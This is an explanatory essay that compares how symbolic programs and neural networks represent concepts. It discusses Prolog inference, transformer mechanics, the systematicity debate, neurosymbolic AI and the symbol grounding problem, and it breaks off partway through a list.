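# Concepts in Neural Networks and in Symbolic Programs: Can a System Represent Concepts and Reason with Them?

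## How programs and neural networks store concepts

A concept is an internal state that stands for a kind of thing, a property or a relation, and that a thinker can reuse in many thoughts. Someone with the concept of a parent can think that Ann is a parent, wonder whether Bob is one, and work out what a grandparent must be. The concept is different from the word "parent", since a French speaker has the same concept but a different word for it. In *Concepts*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts", on which categorization, inference, memory and learning depend. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the main candidates are a mental representation, an ability and an abstract object. Arguments about artificial intelligence mostly concern mental representations, because people disagree about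 what goes on inside the machine.

Researchers have built AI in two main ways. A symbolic program represents objects and rules as symbols, which are discrete tokens that the computer stores, compares and combines according to their form and position alone. Such programs dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Neural networks, which include today's language models, store what they have learned as large arrays of numbers. A small problem about a family shows how differently the two work.

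### The grandparent question in a rule program

Here are three facts and a rule in Prolog, a language that Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created in Marseille in 1972:

```
parent(ann, dan).
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cleo).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line means that Ann is a parent of Dan. In the last line, `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and the capital letters are variables that can stand for any name. So the rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

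Suppose a user enters `grandparent(ann, Z)`, meaning "Of whom is Ann a grandparent?" The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, then goes through these steps:

1. It matches the question to the rule and sets X to `ann`. Two conditions now need to hold: `parent(ann, Y)` and `parent(Y, Z)`.
2. It searches the facts from the top for one that fits `parent(ann, Y)`. The first is `parent(ann, dan)`, so it sets Y to `dan`.
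3. The other condition has become `parent(dan, Z)`. No fact fits, so the interpreter goes back and discards `dan`.
4. The next fact that fits `parent(ann, Y)` is `parent(ann, bob)`, so it sets Y to `bob`.
5. The fact `parent(bob, cleo)` fits `parent(bob, Z)`. The interpreter sets Z to `cleo` and prints the answer.

Each fact is stored in one place, and any rule can use it. To define great-grandparents, a programmer adds one more rule without changing the facts. Anyone who learns the notation can follow the whole inference, including the dead end at Dan. But the interpreter works only by matching tokens, so it would take the same five steps if the programmer replaced `parent` with `q7` on every line.

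### The same question in a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A user can ask it the same question by typing "Ann is a parent of Dan. Ann is a parent of Bob. Bob is a parent of Cleo. So Ann is a grandparent of". A model that answers correctly gives most of the probability to "Cleo".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that gives it a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, write what happens at each layer as

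h_l = h_{l−1} + f_l(h_{l−1})

where h_l is the set of vectors after layer l, one for each token, and f_l is the computation that layer l performs. A layer, in other words, adds something to the vectors that reach it. The list of numbers at one position after one layer is an activation vector.

The two main parts of the computation f_l are attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and adds in more of the value from positions whose keys match the query better. Attention can therefore carry information about Bob to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce a name. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.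 After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with an entry for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

The layers' computations depend on the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, which start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a passage, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the model further on instructions and on tasks with checkable answers, which also only shifts the weights. Developers don't write a grandparent rule or label a number "parent" at any stage.

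Useful distinctions can still arise in this way. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The input gave the network a person and a relationship, and the correct output was the person who stood in that relationship. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people belonged to the same generation or the same side of a family. All the information about the first person had to pass through a layer of just six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation and another tracked the branch of the family. Hinton had supplied none of these features, and identified them only afterwards by examining a drawing of the weights. He tested the network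 on the four remaining facts, and it got all of them right in one run and three in another, though this was a very small test.

A small transformer shows how a network can carry out both steps of the grandparent question. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on sequences that each contained five chains of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C". Each sequence ended with the start of one chain, and the correct output was the end of that chain. For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to guess among the five endings. At around 800 steps its accuracy jumped, and it soon became nearly perfect. The researchers then worked out what each layer did. In family terms, the first layer copies each parent's name to the position of the child. In the second layer, the final position, which holds "Ann",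 attends to the position with a copy of "Ann" attached and retrieves "Bob". In the third, it uses "Bob" to find the position with a copy of "Bob" attached and gets "Cleo".

That is close to what the interpreter did in steps 4 and 5, though here each starting point had only one successor, so no dead end like Dan could come up. The network implements the rule through three sets of weights working together, and no single line states it. Finding this took considerable effort, even in a model built only for this task. A large model trained on all kinds of text may answer the question differently.

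### Having a concept and being readable

People who argue about these systems often confuse whether a system has a concept of parenthood with whether a person can find that concept in it. A system can have the concept without anyone being able to find it, or lack the concept even though someone thinks they have found it.

The word `parent` appears in the Prolog program because a programmer chose an English word, and that choice leaves open whether anything in the program stands for parenthood. A network, by contrast, may contain a pattern that its later layers can use but that looks like noise to everyone outside. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the term "representation", offers the comparison of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for those who have the key.

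To look for concepts inside neural networks, Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories that broke off just before the word for a relationship, such as "grandson". They then decoded vectors from intermediate layers as though they came from the final layer. In every model they tried, the largest with 14 billion weights, words for family relations began to dominate about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier layers may also have held information about the family, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, a decoder can fail when the information is present in another format. Even when decoding succeeds, finding a concept-like pattern does not by itself establish what the pattern does for the system.

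### Four conditions for having a concept

The dispute is mostly about four conditions that an internal state might have to meet to count as a concept of parenthood.

The weakest standard for representation is that a state must carry information about the thing it stands for, which means it must vary with that thing. If some part of an activation vector reliably differs between texts in which Ann is Bob's parent and texts in which she isn't, that part carries information about parenthood. This standard is easy to meet. Baker and colleagues note that a person's heart rate would count as representing their level of excitement.

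The use condition requires the system's behaviour to depend on the state. A pattern can carry information and still fail this condition if no later computation uses that information. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding made information and use the first two of three criteria for representation in language models, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases the use criterion as the claim that representations are causes of the model's behaviour. To test whether a state meets the condition, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes to match.

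Recombination requires that the state combine with others in new arrangements. Whatever stands for parenthood in "Ann is a parent of Bob" should also serve in "Bob is a parent of Ann", in a question about great-grandparents, and in a story about people the system has never met. The Prolog program's symbols meet this requirement, at least in form. The evidence for networks is mixed. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) studied transformers that had to answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" from memory. Judging by how much models of different sizes could learn, a model that answered directly had to store each fact twice, while one that wrote out the intermediate step had to store it only once. A fact that a system must learn again for each place in a chain is not fully reusable. However, Johnston and colleagues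 could not confirm the double storage when they looked for it inside the models.

More recent models do far better on family puzzles, but the wording still matters. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four current models 500 such puzzles in two versions. One version used ordinary words, and the other used made-up relation words with definitions, such as "nuk(x, y) means x is a parent of y." Without visible working, three models got 97 to 98% right with ordinary words and 70 to 93% with made-up ones. The fourth fell from 65 to 29%, partly because it gave many answers from outside the accepted list. When the models could use up to 512 tokens of working, the difference shrank to less than two percentage points for all four. A Prolog program would have scored the same on both versions. Pashby cautions that a model might apply the same operation to parenthood every time and go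 wrong earlier, when connecting the new word to it.

Finally, the state must refer to something in the world. Correlation alone does not seem to be enough, because a state that refers to something can also be wrong about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, yet the person reaches left for an object on the right. Calling that an error requires some account of what the state was supposed to be about. Harding's third criterion is that a representation must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions that are otherwise close to Harding's but leaves this one out. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) raises a further worry about systems that learn from text. It imagines two communities in very different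 worlds whose languages happen to have the same words in the same statistical patterns, and concludes that a model trained on the text could not determine which world the words referred to.

People in this dispute disagree about which of the four conditions a concept has to meet, and this explains some of their disagreement about machines. They also use the word "representation" differently. Baker and colleagues report that machine learning researchers commonly apply it to any state that carries information, while philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there might be no single definition that even they would all accept.

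"Reasoning" here means reaching a conclusion by steps that depend on how concepts are related. The steps need not be in words, and nobody has to be aware of them. In the lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky remark that the family-tree network can "intuit" an answer in a single pass, with no explicit inference. A single pass counts as reasoning if the computation gets from Ann to Cleo by way of Bob because Bob is Ann's child and Cleo's parent, but not if the system has merely stored "Ann, grandparent, Cleo" as a unit, even though the answer is the same.

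Defenders of explicit symbols hold that thought depends on recombining concepts, that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and that only discrete, reusable symbols guarantee this. Critics of symbolic AI reply that naming a symbol `parent` does not give a program the concept of a parent, because nothing in the program connects the symbol to parents. Many neural network researchers think that concepts are learned vectors, perhaps directions in activation space, and that a network can acquire them by predicting text. Others grant that language models learn in great detail how words go together, but deny that this gives the models any concept of what the words are about.

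## The case that reasoning needs explicit symbols

Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the symbolic view its boldest form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. In the Prolog program, `parent(ann, bob)` is an expression that contains three symbols, and the interpreter's matching and substitution are the processes.

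Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to behave intelligently, over roughly the range of situations that humans cope with. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with the existence of symbol systems that aren't generally intelligent, such as payroll programs. They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system, including a human being, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

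Newell and Simon presented this as a claim that evidence could prove false. As evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence, they pointed to twenty years of programs, including chess programs that had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. As evidence that symbols are necessary, they cited experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems, and programs that modelled what those people did. They also argued that psychology had no rival theory detailed enough to test, but neural networks now provide one. The other evidence supports only part of the hypothesis. Success at chess shows that symbols suffice for chess, and what people say while solving a puzzle reveals more about deliberate problem solving than about recognising a face.

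A language model is a physical symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense only if its activation vectors contain symbols that combine into expressions and its computations operate on those expressions. Running on a digital computer isn't enough. If it were, the model's success would confirm the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would have almost no content. Newell and Simon remark that the zeroes and ones in early models of computation were just data and, on the surface, designated nothing. In their history, symbols that designate arrived in 1956, when programmers began to build lists whose entries gave access to other lists. So the bits that store a network's weights don't make the network a symbol system in this sense.

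### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) used a feature of human thought to argue that the mind uses symbols. They were arguing against connectionism, the newly popular view that minds are networks of simple units that pass activation to one another. They agreed with connectionists that minds contain representations, and they accepted that a network of neurons might implement a symbol system, but they disagreed about whether the representations have parts.

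A theory is "Classical", in their sense, if it makes two claims. First, complex representations have constituents, and get their meaning from what the constituents mean and how they are arranged. Second, mental processes respond to this arrangement. For example, a Classical machine might write down P whenever it is given an expression of the form P&Q, meaning "P and Q". This rule depends only on the form, so it works however long or unfamiliar P and Q are.

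Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a toy network in which a node labelled "A&B" activates a node labelled "A". The network makes the same inference, but the label "A&B" is misleading because it contains an "A" and the node has no part that stands for A. The network would run the same way with different labels or none. Spreading each representation over many units wouldn't help, because the individual units need not stand for anything.

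The classical view doesn't require rules to be explicit. An engineer can wire the rule for P&Q into a machine without storing a statement of it in memory. Only the expressions the rule operates on have to be stored as symbols. A network that follows a rule nobody can find written down is therefore not by itself a counterexample to this view.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is productive, meaning that people can think indefinitely many thoughts, and systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones.
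2. Constituents, together with rules that respond to structure, explain why.
3. A network of associated nodes can have one of two related abilities and lack the other.
4. So a network theory either leaves systematicity unexplained or describes the machinery that runs a symbol system.

Productivity was the older argument, and connectionists resisted it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the movement, pointed out that people can barely process a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other sentences with clauses inside clauses are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. People also do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory, not by their knowledge of the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that an engineer can give a classical computer more memory without changing its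 program, but can enlarge a network's memory only by adding units, which makes it a different machine. This last point is dated, because a language model can write out its working and read it back, which gives it extra memory without changing its weights, up to the longest text it can process.

Fodor and Pylyshyn rest their case on systematicity because it doesn't require anyone to grant that human abilities are unbounded. In their example, someone who learns a language from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language like that. They say that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. They extend the claim to animals, arguing that a creature that can learn to choose the picture where the square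 is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the reverse. They see the same pattern in inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four people, can also infer it from a version with three.

If the thought that John loves the girl contains a part for John, a part for the girl and a part for loving, then the thought that the girl loves John can be built from the same parts. The parts must also keep their meaning from one thought to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. That inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had suggested that a network would represent coffee somewhat differently in different contexts, and that these versions would share a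 family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that nobody had described a kind of resemblance that would keep such inferences valid.

In a network of unstructured nodes, by contrast, a node for "John loves the girl" can exist without a node for "the girl loves John". The designer can add the second node, but then the systematicity comes from the designer, and the theory doesn't explain why every human mind has it.

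This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their representations have no constituents, they have no explanation of systematicity. If they arrange the units to act as constituents, with processes that respond to structure, they have built a symbol system out of units, and the classical theory describes how it thinks. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention two other options. Connectionists could accept structured representations and keep association as the process that links them, but they would still have to explain why one thought leads to another that makes sense. Or they could use networks to explain only part of the mind, perhaps the part that draws statistical inferences. Smolensky later answered that vectors can encode structure without containing classical parts. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts encoded this way cannot have causal effects.

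### Guarantees and individual networks

The argument concerns what an architecture guarantees, so a network that handles both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" doesn't refute it. For example, the three-layer transformer in Guo and colleagues' experiment could only guess early in training, but later followed the chains almost perfectly. Its architecture was the same throughout, so an explanation of the ability has to include the training.

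Fodor and Pylyshyn demand a mechanism that ensures systematicity, and in 1988 they saw no candidate except classical architecture. A connectionist can now propose that training and network architecture together are such a mechanism. This would hold if training on ordinary data reliably pushed networks to develop reusable parts, which experiments must test.

The demand for a guarantee also comes from trying to explain why all human minds are systematic. Deciding whether one particular network has concepts doesn't require that guarantee. If the network can use its state for parenthood in new combinations, it meets the recombination condition, even if other networks of the same design don't. The second half of the dilemma is a problem only for connectionism as a new theory of the mind. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's own view, a network that implements a symbol system would have the structure that reasoning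 requires.

It is also doubtful that classical architecture gives the guarantee. Here is a small grammar of the kind they use, in which the arrow means "can consist of":

```
Sentence → Person loves Person
Person → John
Person → the girl
```

This grammar produces four sentences, including "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Now consider another:

```
Sentence → Lover loves Beloved
Lover → John
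Beloved → the girl
```

The second grammar is just as symbolic and just as short, and its sentence has constituents, but it produces only "John loves the girl". The first grammar was systematic because it put John and the girl in the same category, and using symbols doesn't require that. The second grammar has the same fault that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise in a proposal of Hinton's, where a network has one feature for John as the one who acts and an unrelated feature for John as the one acted upon. They also joke that a connectionist could model a mind that infers P from "P and Q" only when it learned the premise on a Tuesday. A Prolog programmer could do the same by adding a condition about the date.

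Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that people are more like the first grammar. Steven Pinker's work on child language found that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. But that is a discovery about children, and a classical theorist has to add it to the theory just as a connectionist would. Symbols do have a real advantage in economy, though they don't guarantee that a system will have a whole family of related thoughts. With constituents, a single line can make John available for every role and so add the whole family, while unstructured nodes need a separate addition for each thought.

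The premise about people is less secure than Fodor and Pylyshyn's tone suggests. They offer no experiments on adults, and on animals they say only that they are "prepared to bet". They grant that they are uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" may still not understand "the man kicked the bucket", though Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms as exceptions. "The flag is red, white and blue" looks like a conjunction, P and Q, but it doesn't imply that the flag is blue. They conclude from such cases that either people don't think in English, or the language of thought connects form and meaning in a subtler way than standard logic does.

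They can also attribute a person's failures to limited memory or attention, as they do with hard sentences. That is reasonable, but the same allowance should then apply to machines. In Pashby's tests, language models had trouble with made-up relation words, but this almost disappeared when they could write out their working. If improvement with pencil and paper shows that a person had the underlying ability all along, it's hard to see why the models' improvement shouldn't count as evidence that they had it too.

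### Rules that hold for every value

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument about variables since the 1990s. In the equation y = 3x + 2, x can be any number, and someone who knows the equation can compute y for a number they have never seen. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) calls this kind of abstraction the essence of computer programs and says that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising.

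The simplest such rule is "the output equals the input". Suppose a researcher trains a simple network, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a four-digit binary number, to copy numbers such as 0010, 0110 and 1100, all of which end in 0. Most people who saw these examples would expect 0111 to give 0111, but the network will probably produce 0110. The standard training method changes each weight that leaves an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so its outgoing weights never change, and the last output unit learns to stay at 0. The network learns to copy the digits that varied in training, while a one-line program that returns its input works for any number.

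The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the programmer gave the program the rule and the network had to find one. "Copy the first three digits and write 0" also fits the training examples. A symbolic program that learned rules from the same examples would have to choose between this rule and the intended one, and would get 0111 right only if its designer had built it to favour the simpler rule. The example therefore shows that this network generalises wrongly, but not that every network must. Researchers later built tests such as SCAN, which measures how far trained networks generalise to new combinations of simple commands.

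### Language models that run programs

Few defenders of symbols still hold Newell and Simon's whole hypothesis, that symbols are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Marcus thinks they are necessary but not sufficient. For thirty years he has argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with an explicit symbolic component. The network handles learning and perception, and the symbolic component applies rules.

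Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, has built systems of this kind. In one, a neural network recognises the objects in a scene, and a symbolic algorithm then answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Mao says that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The combined system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth. The argument about variables predicts this, since a rule for "behind" that works for any two objects doesn't have to be learned again for each pair. But the task is narrow, and the designers knew in advance that the system would need to represent objects and spatial relations. Mao hopes that future systems will invent their own symbols.

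Marcus's 2025 essay makes a larger claim, that the leading AI companies have vindicated neurosymbolic AI without admitting it. In 2023 OpenAI began to let its language models write programs in Python, an ordinary programming language, and pass them to an interpreter to run. The interpreter is as symbolic as the Prolog one, so the combination counts as neurosymbolic. Marcus offers several pieces of evidence that it works better than a network alone:

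- Researchers at Apple had models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between pegs, without using code. The models broke down at eight rings. Another group got much better results when it had models such as OpenAI's o3 write code for the puzzle.
- ChatGPT, apparently without an interpreter, produced a crossword in which it listed "REACT" as a word going down where the letters actually spelled "RCRCT". With code, o3 built correct grids quickly.
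- At the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, a chart of scores on the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam showed a large improvement when the model had tools. Without them, extra computing power was bringing smaller and smaller gains.

The crossword comparison is informal and involves two different models, so the interpreter may not be the only cause of the difference. Marcus also doesn't separate the kinds of tools that Grok 4 used, though looking up a fact helps in a different way from carrying out an algorithm. The Hanoi results are stronger evidence, because moving eight rings takes at least 255 moves, all by the same short rule, and a program applies that rule without error.

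Still, these results support a weaker claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. They show that a system does better on some problems when part of it manipulates symbols exactly, but not that the network's own thinking, if it does any, must consist of symbols. The network had to understand the puzzle, or do whatever it does in place of understanding, well enough to write the right program. Defenders of neural networks compare the interpreter to a person's calculator. Marcus partly agrees, saying that the code itself comes from a system that depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, and that attaching an interpreter to a language model probably doesn't integrate the two enough.

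Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, again reject the idea that AI needs only scaling, and point to persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. In a post on X that followed the 2025 essay, Marcus says he does not see it as a failure that AI companies now surround their models with such tools, and that he has called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the language model. Under such a broad definition, almost any success by a model with tools confirms the view. A more informative experiment gives the same model the same problems with and without a particular tool.

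Many AI researchers seem to share at least some of Marcus's doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025) and received 475 responses, according to AIhub. The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and more than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The 76% figure doesn't fully support Scientific American's description of the result as a verdict that neural networks alone will not be enough, because a researcher could expect existing approaches to fail and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed.

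Some prominent researchers disagree with the majority, including Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award. He told Nature, which first published the Scientific American article, that adding hand-made symbolic parts "is probably a mistake", because methods that rely on learning and computing power have repeatedly overtaken them. The survey also predates the models of the past year and a half, and "half symbolic" has no agreed meaning. Respondents might disagree, for example, about whether a language model with a Python interpreter qualifies.

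## The case that a symbol's name gives a program no concept

The Prolog interpreter answers the grandparent question in the same five steps whether the programmer writes `parent` or `q7`. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used this kind of fact to criticize his own field. He objected to what he called wishful mnemonics, names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do.

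Descriptive names do no harm in most software. Anyone can check that a routine named SORT puts a list in order. But nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program that understands English, so a researcher who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott thought such names misled many people, and the researcher most of all. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding. Another option was a name that describes the operation, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, so that readers could ask whether finding intersections in a network of nodes has much to do with understanding.

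### Renaming a semantic network

McDermott made the same complaint about semantic networks, which store knowledge as nodes with labelled links between them. One of his examples was a network in which happiness is a state of mind. Here is a slightly longer version:

```
IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)
IS-A(GRIEF, STATE-OF-MIND)
FEELS(ANN, HAPPINESS)
```

Suppose the program also has a rule that if FEELS(x, y) and IS-A(y, z), then FEELS(x, z). It will conclude FEELS(ANN, STATE-OF-MIND), and a reader might take this for a small piece of psychology. McDermott's test is to replace the names with codes:

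```
G1070(G1074, G1073)
G1070(G1075, G1073)
G1071(G1076, G1074)
```

The program now concludes G1071(G1076, G1073) by the same rule. Two nodes still have the same kind of link to a third, and a fourth node still has a different kind of link to one of the first two. But a reader can't tell that the network is about feelings. It could equally record that spaniels and poodles are dogs and that Ben owns a spaniel, in which case the conclusion means that Ben owns a dog.

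The codes also show how little the network contained about happiness before the renaming. The only difference between HAPPINESS and GRIEF is that Ann has a link to one of them. If Ann were grieving, the programmer would write FEELS(ANN, GRIEF), and the renamed network would have exactly the same form. So the program would draw the same conclusions about Ann whether she was happy or grieving.

Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *Truly Part Of You*, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." A reader objected that most tokens appear in more than one fact. If a program also stores that waves produce interference patterns and that light does too, someone could recover a deleted link between light and waves. This is a good objection to judging all semantic networks by a three-line example. Adding that grief follows a loss and that happy people smile would rule out the interpretation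 about dogs. Each added fact excludes some interpretations, but it does so with more tokens that also need interpreting.

Renaming a program's symbols changes nothing that the program does. If the program had the concept of happiness, it would still have it afterward, though its code would look just as obscure as that of a program without the concept. The renaming test therefore shows only that a symbol's name is a bad reason to believe a program has a concept, not that the program lacks it.

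### Knowledge that a program can regenerate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, also proposed in the same essay testing whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after someone deleted it. His example is a program that stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen as a bare fact. If someone deletes that line, the program can't give the answer until a person types it back in, whereas a child who can count could work it out.

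Yudkowsky argues that the experiences that lead a person to a belief also connect it to other knowledge, to the senses and to action. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise the next beaver without knowing the word, while a person who has only heard facts about "beavers" might not recognise one.

This test doesn't count against symbols in general, because a program with a rule for addition would pass it. The Prolog program passes for the fact that Ann is Cleo's grandparent, which it never stored but can derive. It fails for `parent(bob, cleo)`, which it couldn't recover if someone deleted it. But a person who forgot the name of Bob's child couldn't deduce it either.

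Readers of the essay raised similar difficulties. One said that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language. Another, who derived things when needed instead of learning them by rote, pointed out that knowledge stored so compactly is hard to recover if parts go missing. Failing to regenerate something can therefore be a sign of efficient storage. The test is most useful for general rules that have reasons behind them, since someone who knows the reason can reconstruct the rule.

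### A sprinkler network without its labels

Rules and semantic networks are not the only models with readable names. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed networks that represent causes and probabilities, and a standard example has five variables. The season affects both how likely it is to rain and how likely the sprinkler is to be on. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The network amounts to this formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

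P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Once someone fills in the probabilities, a program can calculate how likely it is that it rained, given that the sidewalk is slippery.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, points out that the mathematics doesn't depend on the labels. The code for the rain-and-sprinkler network could also model how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those two affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. With random strings for labels, the network looks much less readable. Rain and the sprinkler occupy matching places in the formula, so a reader without the labels could distinguish them only by the numbers.

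Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, uses this to challenge the common belief that symbolic and probabilistic models are interpretable while neural networks aren't. In his view, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably and only to trees has interpreted that neuron. To interpret a node labelled "tree", a researcher would have to ignore the label and find out whether the node tracks trees. Wentworth argues that this is the same problem, and that people are no better at solving it for symbolic models. He adds that it may be lucky that neural networks are overtaking symbolic models, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled unit means.

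One reader accepted the main point but thought the title went too far. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The reader suspected that a symbolic model with general intelligence would also be too large to interpret, with billions of unlabelled nodes that an algorithm had inferred from data. Another reader expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

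A reader can follow what a model does with a variable without knowing what the variable stands for. Even with random labels, a reader can see that the fifth variable in the sprinkler network depends on the other three causes only through the fourth. A reader can't see such a structure at a glance in a neural network's weights. People who design a model also constrain what its variables can mean. If an engineer connects a rain gauge to one of the variables, anyone can trace that variable's input back to the gauge.

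The connection between a variable's name and what it stands for can change over time. When programmers add to a large program, they sometimes start using an old variable for something broader than its name suggests, which causes many bugs.

Wentworth is right that a label is not evidence of what a variable represents, and that someone has to check it against what the variable does. But he goes too far in treating this check as the whole of interpretability. People can make the check for a small model they designed, and they can also follow the model's steps. His claim holds best for very large models that an algorithm has learned from data, where no designer decided what each variable would stand for. A later section covers whether people can read symbolic systems of that size.

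### The symbol grounding problem

The renaming test shows that names do nothing inside the program, which raises the question of what could connect a symbol to what it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks how a program's symbols could have meaning within the program itself, without depending on the people who interpret them.

Harnad took the problem from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. Suppose a program could answer questions in written Chinese so well that nobody could distinguish it from a native speaker. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined carrying out the program by hand. He would receive Chinese characters, follow rules that mention only their shapes, and send back other characters. He would answer as well as a native speaker without understanding a word. A computer running the program does only what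 he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. This answer, which his defenders find decisive, works only if he would be aware of any understanding that the memorised program produced. If a concept is an internal state that plays a certain role, someone could carry out the steps that produce such a state without having the concept.

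Harnad's own example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would explain one unknown string of characters using other unknown strings, so the learner could go from entry to entry forever without finding out what any of them meant. This example doesn't depend on what anyone is aware of. People have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but Harnad thinks they succeeded because they already had a first language and experience of the world.

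Defenders of symbolic AI usually reply that symbols get their meaning when the system has the right connection to the world, such as through cameras and robot arms. Harnad agrees that a connection is necessary, but objects that this reply treats it as a minor addition, when picking out the horses in a scene from the light that reaches a camera is a large part of what intelligence has to do. Searle objects that signals from a robot's camera would reach the man in the Chinese room as further meaningless symbols.

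Harnad proposed to build up from the senses in three stages:

- Iconic representations are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can compare them to judge how similar two horses look.
- Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples with feedback.
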